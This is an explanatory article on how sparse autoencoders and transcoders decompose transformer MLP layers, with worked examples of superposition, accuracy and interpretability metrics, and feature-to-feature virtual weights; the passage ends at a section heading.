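# Sparse decomposition of MLP layers in language models: interpretability and the cost in accuracy

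## What does an MLP layer compute, and why is it hard to read?

A large language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Most of these models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. MLP layers contain about two-thirds of the parameters in the models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), so an explanation of how a language model works has to include them.

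Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a model arrives at its output by studying its weights and internal activity. Much of their work on MLP layers uses sparse decomposition. They describe the layer as, or replace it with, a larger collection of parts, only a few of which are active for any one token, and hope that a person can understand each part on its own. The replacement usually doesn't match the layer exactly, so the gain in readability comes with some loss of accuracy.

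### The layer as a sum of neurons

Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes from block to block. Every attention layer and every MLP layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the transformer, which underlies most later work on circuits, the subcomputations inside a model that produce a particular behaviour.

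In its plain form the MLP layer computes

y = Dᵀ f(Eᵀx)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer (the residual stream after a normalising step) and y is the vector that the layer adds to the stream. Both have width O. The encoder matrix E has O rows and H columns, so Eᵀx is a list of H numbers. The nonlinear function f acts on each of these numbers separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero; GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. The result, z = f(Eᵀx), holds the layer's H hidden units, and the decoder matrix D, with H rows and O columns, maps them back to width O. Some models also add constants, called biases, which the formula leaves out.

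H is usually several times O. If H is 4O, E and D together hold 8O² weights and the four matrices of a standard attention layer hold 4O², which gives the figure of two-thirds.

The same formula can be written neuron by neuron. Let eᵢ be column i of E and dᵢ row i of D. Then

y = Σᵢ f(eᵢ·x) dᵢ

Each term of the sum is one neuron. The dot product eᵢ·x measures how far the input points along the neuron's input direction eᵢ, and the function f turns that number into the neuron's activation zᵢ. The neuron then adds its output direction dᵢ, which is the same for every token, to the stream, scaled by zᵢ. The layer contains only these H terms, so a person who understood when each neuron is active and what its output direction does later in the model would understand the layer.

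### Gated layers

Recent models mostly use a variant with one more matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers built on the gated linear unit (GLU), in which a gate matrix G supplies a multiplier for every hidden unit:

y = Dᵀ( f(Gᵀx) ⊙ Eᵀx )

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If f is the Swish function, t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), the layer is called SwiGLU; with GELU it is called GEGLU. To keep the number of weights the same with three matrices instead of two, Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in a model of width 768. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better, was 1.677 for the plain ReLU layer, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA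 and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU.

A gated neuron contributes f(gᵢ·x)(eᵢ·x) dᵢ. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that such a neuron detects two directions and writes one, and that its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The same neuron can therefore add its output direction to the residual stream in one context and subtract it in another.

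This makes even a fairly simple neuron hard to describe. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model. Its output direction nearly matches the model's direction for the token "again", while its gate and input directions both point roughly the opposite way. On about 20 million tokens of text, gᵢ·x was positive and eᵢ·x was negative in 67.7% of cases, so the neuron was subtracting "again", typically before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". From the weights alone, one would expect the two numbers to share a sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive. The clearest pattern appeared in the roughly 17% of cases where both were negative, with the strongest activations where "again" was a plausible next word, for instance after "once". Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious pattern for the other two sign combinations.

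### Why neurons, and not some other directions?

The hidden units are coordinates of a vector, and coordinates can often be chosen freely. If f did nothing, a plain layer would compute y = DᵀEᵀx. For any rotation R of the hidden space, we could then replace Eᵀ with REᵀ and Dᵀ with DᵀRᵀ. The two rotations would cancel, leaving the output the same, but every hidden unit would be a different mixture of the old ones. No set of axes in such a layer would be more meaningful than any other.

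An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. Let f be ReLU and let the hidden vector be (1, −1). Applying ReLU directly gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the layer's behaviour depends on the neurons, which are the axes along which f acts.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a privileged basis. It encourages meaningful directions to line up with neurons during training but does not guarantee that they will. The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity of its own, so in theory its coordinates are arbitrary. In practice they are somewhat privileged too, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

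### Polysemantic neurons

The incentive often fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. We can't tell which of the four triggers is present just from seeing that this neuron is active. Its output direction also has no single obvious purpose, because the neuron writes the same direction for a citation as for a Korean sentence.

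By 2023 researchers had good reason to think such neurons were common. Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that use only k neurons to predict whether a property is present. In the early layers they found many neurons that each respond to a large collection of unrelated word sequences, and a compound such as "social security" corresponded to a combination of several of these neurons. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to track broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code, but they cautioned that their methods could not establish that a neuron responds to only one thing.

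These findings are now partly historical. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, attributed most of the apparent opacity to bad tools and a failure of imagination, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The findings are still the reason the methods in the following sections exist.

### Superposition

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, giving each concept its own direction across several neurons. A small case shows how this can work. Let two neurons, z₁ and z₂, carry three concepts: Korean text (A), legal citations (B) and computer code (C), each either absent or present with strength 1. Korean text activates the first neuron, a legal citation activates the second, and code activates both. A later layer can then recover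 the concepts with three ReLU units:

| Present in the text | z₁ | z₂ | Reading for A: ReLU(z₁ − z₂) | Reading for B: ReLU(z₂ − z₁) | Reading for C: ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, but the later layer can still identify each concept correctly as long as only one occurs at a time. The last row shows what happens when two occur together: a Korean text containing a legal citation produces the same activations as code, so the later layer treats it as code. Superposition is therefore more useful when concepts are rare, because they seldom occur together. If two concepts each occur independently on one token in a hundred, this confusion affects one token in ten thousand. If each occurred on half of all tokens, it would affect a quarter of them.

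Elhage, Hume and colleagues say a representation is in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse, where the columns of the matrix W are the concepts' directions. This is always true when there are more concepts than dimensions. In the example, the direction for code, (1, 1), is the sum of the other two, so no linear map can separate all three, and reading them requires a nonlinearity to filter out the interference.

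The same researchers also saw superposition emerge in a small network trained to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. With dense concepts, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a wide layer could in principle hold many concepts with little interference between any two. The researchers called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over from toy networks to real language models.

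A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several concepts. Superposition is a hypothesis about why this happens, but polysemanticity can have other causes. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations z₁ and z₂, and only two concepts. The first concept produces activations (2, 1) and the second produces (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so both are polysemantic, but nothing is in superposition. A change of axes is enough to separate the concepts exactly, even when both are present: (2z₁ − z₂)/3 recovers the first and (2z₂ − z₁)/3 recovers the second.

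Bricken and colleagues describe a less obvious cause, which is that a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss than one that responds to a single context. In their example, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts that never overlap, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only in the first context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two of the contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues also trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Training a language model to be sparse therefore doesn't guarantee readable neurons. *On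 the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites further work in which a sparsity penalty or noise produced polysemantic neurons even when there were enough dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts correspond to directions spread over many neurons, one can leave the model alone and search for the directions afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for one activation vector at a time. Write a for the vector, which may be the hidden units z or a point in the residual stream. The SAE approximates it as

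a ≈ b + Σⱼ cⱼ vⱼ, with cⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ·(a − b) + βⱼ)

Each vⱼ is a learned direction, and unit j together with its direction is called a feature, which is meant to represent one concept. The number cⱼ is the feature's strength on the current token, and wⱼ, b and βⱼ are other learned weights and constants. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, λ Σⱼ |cⱼ|, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between low error and few active features. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty. It computes all the strengths, keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of indirectly through λ.

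Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-block transformer, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail and judged its typical feature interpretable, and more interpretable than the neurons. The SAEs' squared-error objective may help, because the polysemantic neuron's advantage in their four-context example came from the loss used to train language models and may not exist under squared error.

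### What an SAE leaves unexplained

An SAE decomposes a vector, but understanding an MLP layer also requires knowing how the layer computes its output from its input. Separate dictionaries of input and output features do not show this. The decoder half of the layer is easy to understand. If the SAE describes the hidden units z, a feature with direction vⱼ and coefficient cⱼ contributes cⱼ Dᵀvⱼ to the output, and Dᵀvⱼ is the same on every token. The step from the input to the hidden units is harder to understand.

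Suppose the input x contains a feature with direction u, and that some feature after the layer depends on how far y points along a direction r. If the strength of the first feature rises slightly, the amount of r in the output changes at the rate

Σᵢ f′(eᵢ·x) (eᵢ·u) (dᵢ·r)

The weights and the dictionaries fix the two products in the sum that contain u and r, but the slope f′(eᵢ·x) changes with the input. With ReLU, the slope is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive, and whether the neuron is active depends on everything else in x.

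Even with two neurons, the connection between an earlier feature and a later one can vary too much across tokens to be useful as a general statement. Suppose the earlier feature's direction u raises the input of both neurons equally, and the first neuron writes +1 along the later feature's direction r while the second writes −1. The earlier feature then promotes the later one on tokens where only the first neuron is active, suppresses it where only the second is active, and has no net effect where both are active. The problem is worse in a gated layer, because the slope for each neuron becomes f′(gᵢ·x)(gᵢ·u)(eᵢ·x) + f(gᵢ·x)(eᵢ·u), which varies continuously with x even if no neuron switches on or off.

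In a real layer the sum runs over thousands of neurons, and few of its terms can be ignored. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE features tend to be dense combinations of neurons, so tracing one feature through the layer may involve too many nonlinearities to track. The practical alternative is to measure the connection on one input, using the gradient or patching, which means changing an activation and rerunning the model.

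Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the limits of patching with a feature for Polish last names. Patching may show that this feature affects a later feature, after the layer, on a given sentence. It does not show whether English last names would have had the same effect, or whether the later feature is inactive on some sentences where the Polish one is active. Averaging over many sentences gives a more general number but loses what happened on each one.

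Attention layers are easier to analyze. Once the attention pattern is known, a token receives a linear function of the other tokens' vectors, and the connection between two features through a given attention head is a constant multiplied by the attention weight. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, could not find such constants for an MLP layer, where every connection between features holds only for small changes around one input. Both groups therefore turned to transcoders, which replace the MLP layer with a wide, sparsely active one whose neurons serve as the features.

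## How are accuracy, sparsity and interpretability measured?

Researchers judge a sparse replacement for an MLP layer by how few parts it uses on each token, how closely it matches the layer, and how well a person can understand the parts. They can count the parts and calculate the match, but they have only indirect tests of understanding, and some of these tests also give high scores to networks that have learned nothing.

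### Sparsity

The measure of sparsity is K, the average number of neurons, features or experts active on a token. It is often written L0, after the L0 norm, which counts a vector's nonzero entries. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that training SAEs with the penalty λ Σⱼ |cⱼ| lowers K but also shrinks the strengths of the features that stay active. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests run on more than 200 SAEs, gives the usual range for SAEs as 20 to 200 active features.

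Two methods with the same K aren't necessarily equally simple, because K counts units, and a unit can be much larger in one method than in another. An active transcoder neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the output, while an active expert in a Mixture of Decoders applies a whole linear map.

### Error in the output

Let y be the original layer's output and ŷ the stand-in's output for the same input x. The mean squared error is

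MSE = E‖y − ŷ‖²

where E is the average over tokens. Its size depends on the scale of the layer's outputs, which can differ greatly between layers. Dividing by the error of a trivial stand-in that always returns the mean output ȳ removes the scale:

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

This is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a stand-in that does no better than predicting the mean. Gao and colleagues call the same quantity normalized MSE, and many papers report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU. For an SAE, the activation vector it reconstructs replaces y.

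### Change in predictions

The other way to measure accuracy is to put the stand-in into the model, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the predictions. Let p(t) be the original model's probability for next token t, and q(t) the probability after the replacement. If t* is the token that really comes next in the text, the increase in cross-entropy is

ΔCE = E[ln p(t*) − ln q(t*)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two sets of probabilities over the whole vocabulary:

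KL = E[Σₜ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))]

Suppose a layer has output width 2 and returns (3, 1) and (−3, −1) for its only two inputs. The mean output is (0, 0), and each output lies at a squared distance of 10 from it. A stand-in that returns (3, 0) and (−3, 0) has a squared error of 1 on each input. Its mean squared error (MSE) is therefore 1 and its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 1/10, so it explains 90% of the variance.

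Suppose the rest of the model chooses between two next tokens, A and B, and the log-odds for A are twice the second coordinate. For the first input, the original model gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.881. With the stand-in, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 0.5. The table also includes a second stand-in, which gets the first coordinate wrong instead.

| Output for the first input | Squared error | FVU | Probability of A | Loss if A comes next | KL |
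|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0 |
| First stand-in: (3, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.328 |
| Second stand-in: (2, 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0 |

If A comes next, the first stand-in raises the loss by 0.566. If B comes next, it lowers the loss by 1.434, because the original model gave B a probability of only 0.119. KL is the average of these two changes, weighted by the original model's probabilities: 0.881 × 0.566 − 0.119 × 1.434 = 0.328. KL is never negative, but increases and decreases in cross-entropy can cancel across a text, so ΔCE can be small even when the model's predictions on particular tokens change a lot.

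### Why a small error can do large damage

The two stand-ins in the table have the same FVU, but only one changes the predictions. Squared error weights every direction equally, but a model's later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others.

The effect of an SAE's reconstruction error on a model's predictions depends on the error's direction as well as its size. In GPT-2 small, researchers had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the predictions far more than moving it the same distance in a random direction, which suggested that something was wrong with the reconstructions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced this gap but attributed much of it to the use of uniformly random directions, since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. When they instead moved the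 activation along the difference between two other real activations, the KL was generally closer to that of the SAE, although how close varied considerably by layer.

End-to-end SAEs, which researchers train to preserve the model's predictions, generally show the opposite pattern, with a high squared error and a low KL. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used both measures to train *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. They trained on squared error first, then briefly fine-tuned a few of the SAEs and transcoders on a weighted sum of squared error and KL.

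The effect of an error can also depend on the layer where it enters. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced the residual stream of Llama-3-8B with SAE reconstructions at one layer at a time. The model's top prediction stayed the same on only 0.8% of tokens when they did this at layer 4, and on 67% at layer 30. Part of the difference arose because the reconstructions themselves were worse in the early layers. The rest arose because early errors grew sharply within one or two blocks, while late errors barely grew. These figures may overstate the usual damage, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept a fixed number of the strongest features even for SAEs that might have been trained with another rule. In GPT-2 small, the effect depended much less on depth.

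### Why replacing one layer looks harmless

Because the residual stream is a sum, a replacement that gets one layer's term wrong leaves all the other terms in place. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports that replacing single MLP layers in models of up to 2 billion parameters raised the loss by only 0.4% to 1.6%. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how much the loss would rise if the layer were removed.

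"Loss recovered" supplies that comparison. If H is the original loss, H* the loss with the stand-in and H₀ the loss with the layer's output set to zero, the score is

(H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

If a model's loss is 3.00 with the original layer and 3.03 with the stand-in, the loss has increased by 1%. If removing the layer raises the loss only to 3.20, the stand-in has recovered 0.17 of a possible 0.20, or 85%, which is much less impressive than the 1% increase suggests.

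The score is less informative when the replaced vector is the whole residual stream. Setting the stream to zero ruins the model's predictions, so H₀ is very high and almost any reconstruction scores well. With an H₀ of 12, the same loss of 3.03 would count as 99.7% recovered. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4 that recovered 98.2% of the loss. Yet GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions substituted in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer to report this compute equivalent, which is easier to interpret but requires knowing how the model's loss falls with training compute.

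The results of replacing single layers can't be added up to predict the result of replacing every layer, because each replacement would then receive inputs that earlier replacements had already distorted.

### The sparsity-accuracy frontier

A stand-in with fewer active parts usually makes larger errors, so researchers train each method at several values of K and plot the error against K. The curve of best results is the method's sparsity-accuracy frontier.

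One method dominates another if it has a lower error at every K, and so needs fewer active parts for any given error. If method P has an FVU of 0.20 at K = 32 and 0.15 at K = 64, and method Q has 0.25 and 0.18, P dominates Q over this range. If Q instead reached 0.12 at K = 64, the curves would cross, and the better choice would depend on how many active parts a user could accept. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on the range of K tested. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE designs differed clearly below K = 100, but that most were about equal between 100 and 500.

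The number of features in the dictionary has to be similar too, because a larger dictionary makes it easier to get a low error. For example, a dictionary with one feature for every possible activation vector would reconstruct every vector perfectly at K = 1. It would beat every other method on error and sparsity, but it would explain nothing because it would just be a list of the vectors.

A less extreme version of the problem occurs in practice. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words starting with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but the SAE can activate one fewer feature by building the first letter into the "snake" feature and leaving the general one off. The general feature then has exceptions that can't be predicted from its description. Researchers call this feature absorption, and training for sparsity encourages it. Karvonen and colleagues found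 that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, had less absorption than other designs and came first on five of their eight tests in the usual range of K, despite a slightly worse frontier.

Some papers plot the frontier on other axes. Paulo and colleagues, for example, compare the increase in loss with an interpretability score, and report that skip transcoders dominate SAEs on these axes.

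### Substitutes for interpretability

No formula measures whether a person could understand a feature. The most common substitute is an automated explanation score. A language model reads passages on which the feature is active and writes a short description, such as "words for measurements". A second call to a language model, the judge, then has to use the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. There are three main versions:

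- In *detection*, the judge decides which passages contain a token that activates the feature.
- In *fuzzing*, each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.
- In *simulation*, the judge predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. This is the most expensive version.

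Paulo and colleagues gave the explaining model 40 examples per feature, four from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and tested detection and fuzzing on 50 active and 50 inactive passages. Including weak activations makes the test harder, because a feature can look consistent in its strongest examples but much less consistent in weaker ones. The choice of inactive passages also affects the score. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it can still score well because randomly chosen inactive passages seldom contain the word.

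Anthropic's interpretability team designed two tests that are stricter in this respect (*Circuits Updates*, 2024). In the sort evaluation, the judge sees the strongest examples of two features and decides which feature a new example belongs to. This tests whether similar features are distinguishable. In the contrastive evaluation, the judge sees two sentences that differ in a single concept and picks the one that activates the feature. This catches, for instance, a "flower" feature that is active for one kind of flower but not another. The team used these tests to check whether newer SAE designs, which had better frontiers, were more interpretable or only better at optimizing K. The newer designs beat the original one, but the tests were too coarse to rank them against each other.

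Sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues applied to neurons, also works on features. Researchers pick the k features whose average activity differs most between two groups of labelled texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and train a probe on those features. High accuracy at k = 1 means a single feature tracks the concept fairly well. The method covers only concepts that have labelled texts.

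Steering tests whether a feature affects the model's behaviour by changing the feature's strength and observing the output. In the RAVEL benchmark, researchers transfer selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it avoids side effects.

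### The random-network control

If these scores detect what a model has learned, they should be much lower for an untrained model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of the trained models and of versions with random weights, then scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in one-block transformers. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, the scores fell to near chance. Fuzzing can therefore detect a lack of structure, but the random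 models have structure that it counts as interpretable.

The sparse structure that an SAE finds in an untrained network may come from the text itself. If an input is a sparse combination of concept directions, x = Vc with few nonzero entries in c, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WV)c, a sparse combination of the same concepts with new directions. An SAE could recover these directions even though the network was never trained. Random layers with a nonlinearity may also make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues left open which effect matters more.

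Features from the trained and random models differed in what they responded to. One measure of this is the entropy of a feature's activity over different tokens, which is zero if the feature responds to only one. This entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models. A feature for a single word is easy to describe, so it gets a high explanation score whether or not the model has computed anything of interest.

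*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with partly random ones, using a trained language model for both. The paper concludes that its partly random baselines match ordinary SAEs, but this depends on the baseline. In Gemma-2-2B, SAEs whose feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions had an average explanation score of 0.88, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. That constraint still lets a unit vector have a component of 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction, so training could change these features considerably. SAEs with completely fixed random directions did better than one might expect but substantially worse than ordinary SAEs, with an explained variance of 0.58 against 0.85 and a RAVEL score of about 0.6 against about 0.73.

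Their synthetic experiment is stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction error. They generated vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

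Neither control shows that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. A high explanation score shows that someone can predict when a feature is active, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the model learned the feature or uses it. Differences between methods tested on the same model with the same judge are more informative than absolute scores, unless the higher-scoring method just found more single-word features. Better tests may be possible where the true concepts are known. In experiments on labelled images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that one measure, TAPAScore, dropped to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, while another, CKNNA, was higher for an untrained SAE than for trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues did not run their baselines on transcoders and don't claim that the gaps would be the same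 there.

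## How does a transcoder replace an MLP layer with sparse neurons?

A transcoder is itself an MLP layer of the plain form described earlier, with an encoder, a nonlinearity and a decoder. It has many more neurons than the original layer, but only a few of them are active on any one token. Researchers train it to match the original layer's output on the same input. If the match is good, they can study the transcoder's neurons in place of the original ones. Researchers usually call the transcoder's neurons features, as they do with SAEs.

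### Architecture and loss

For an input x, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(Eᵀx + β)

ŷ = Dᵀz + b

E and D are now the transcoder's own matrices, and β and b are biases. As in the original layer, feature i has an input direction eᵢ, an activation zᵢ and an output direction dᵢ. The result ŷ is an estimate of the original layer's output y, and training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error. The second is the L1 penalty from the sparse autoencoder, without the absolute value because ReLU activations are never negative. A TopK transcoder has no penalty and instead keeps only the K largest activations.

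The loss differs from that of an SAE only in what the network receives and what it has to return:

| Network | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the layer's input | x | x |
| SAE on the layer's output | y | y |
| Transcoder | x | y |

A transcoder has to map x to y, which neither SAE does. Its encoder therefore shows which input directions activate each feature, and its decoder shows what the feature adds to the residual stream.

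With a plain L1 penalty, training could reduce the penalty without making the activations any sparser. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every output direction halves the penalty but leaves ŷ unchanged. Ge and colleagues prevented this by capping the length of each output direction at 1. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) instead multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its output direction.

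The second side effect, which SAEs share, is that the activations of active features are too small. Suppose the correct output is g times a feature's output direction, which has length 1, and no other feature is active. If the feature's activation is z, the loss is (g − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = g − λ/2, so the penalty pulls the activation λ/2 below its correct value. Ge and colleagues addressed this after training by freezing the encoder, which kept the same features active, and retraining the decoder and a scale factor for each feature on the squared error alone.

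### One token through a small transcoder

For example, suppose a transcoder has four features, input and output width 2, and no output bias. For the input x = (2, 1), the original layer outputs y = (1.0, 0.9).

| Feature | Input direction eᵢ | Bias βᵢ | eᵢ·x + βᵢ | Activation zᵢ | Output direction dᵢ | Added to ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.9, 1.2) |
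| 2 | (0, 1) | −2 | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.5) |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

Features 1 and 3 are active, so K is 2 on this token. Their contributions add up to ŷ = (0.9, 0.7), which misses y by 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second, for a squared error of 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.2, and the total loss is 0.25.

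A TopK version of the same transcoder with K = 1 would keep only feature 1. Its output would be (0.9, 1.2), and its squared error would be 0.10, twice as large as before. Feature 3 would be off despite its positive score on this token, because feature 1 scored higher.

### Training at full size

To get training data, researchers run the language model over ordinary text and record x and y at the chosen layer for every token. The language model's weights stay fixed, and each layer gets its own transcoder.

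Dunefsky and colleagues gave their transcoders 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions and trained them on 60 million tokens. Ge and colleagues used the same ratio in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, so each transcoder had 24,576 features, compared with 3,072 neurons in the original MLP layer. They trained on a billion tokens, which took about 20 hours per transcoder on one A100 GPU. Although transcoders make the computation on each token simpler to describe, at this width the encoders and decoders for all 12 layers contain about 453 million weights, more than three times as many as GPT-2 small itself.

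Later transcoders are often wider. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits with ReLU transcoders of 163,840 features each. Some researchers have also replaced ReLU. Turner and colleagues used JumpReLU, which sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. This keeps weak evidence from activating a feature without reducing the feature's response to strong evidence. All of these transcoders compute ŷ only from the sparse features, whereas skip transcoders, covered in the next section, add a direct linear path from x to ŷ.

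### How one feature influences another

The main reason to prefer a transcoder to an SAE is that it makes the connections between features easier to compute. Take a feature j in an early layer and a feature i in a later one, each belonging to its layer's transcoder. The early feature adds zⱼdⱼ to the residual stream. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the later layer receives

zⱼdⱼ + (everything else)

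The normalising step then divides this vector by a number s, which depends on the token. It may also subtract a mean and rescale the coordinates, but these operations are linear, and we can absorb them into eᵢ. The later feature takes the dot product of the result with eᵢ. Before ReLU, its value is therefore

zⱼ (dⱼ·eᵢ)/s + (everything else)·eᵢ/s + βᵢ

The first term is the early feature's direct contribution. It contains the activation zⱼ, which depends on the input, and the dot product dⱼ·eᵢ, which is fixed after training. The scale s also varies, but it divides all contributions to a feature on a given token equally, so their relative sizes don't change. Later papers often call the dot product a virtual weight because it acts like a weight from one feature to the other but isn't stored in the model.

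In the small example, let s be 1 and let x be the sum of the outputs of two earlier features, P and Q. Feature P has activation 2 and output direction (1, 0), and feature Q has activation 1 and output direction (0, 1). Feature 3 has input direction (1, −1), so its virtual weight is +1 from P and −1 from Q. On this token, P contributes +2, Q contributes −1 and the bias contributes −0.5, for a total of 0.5, as in the table. On another token, where P and Q both have activation 1, the same virtual weights and bias give −0.5, so feature 3 is off.

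A transcoder lets researchers answer a kind of question that patching could not. For example, if one feature responds to Polish last names and another to English ones, a researcher can compare the virtual weights connecting each to the same later feature without running the model on any sentence.

Connections between tokens also include the attention weight A. If W is the attention head's fixed matrix, feature j at an earlier token contributes A zⱼ (Wdⱼ)·eᵢ to feature i at the current token, ignoring scaling. Dunefsky et al. and Ge et al. both take A as given when they trace a contribution through a head, so the trace shows what information moved between tokens but not why the head attended where it did.

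That omission can hide the influence of an important word. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of attribution to transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. They gave a model the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the resulting graph, "National" had almost no influence on the answer. The researchers suspect it acted mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

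### Why the original layer doesn't allow this

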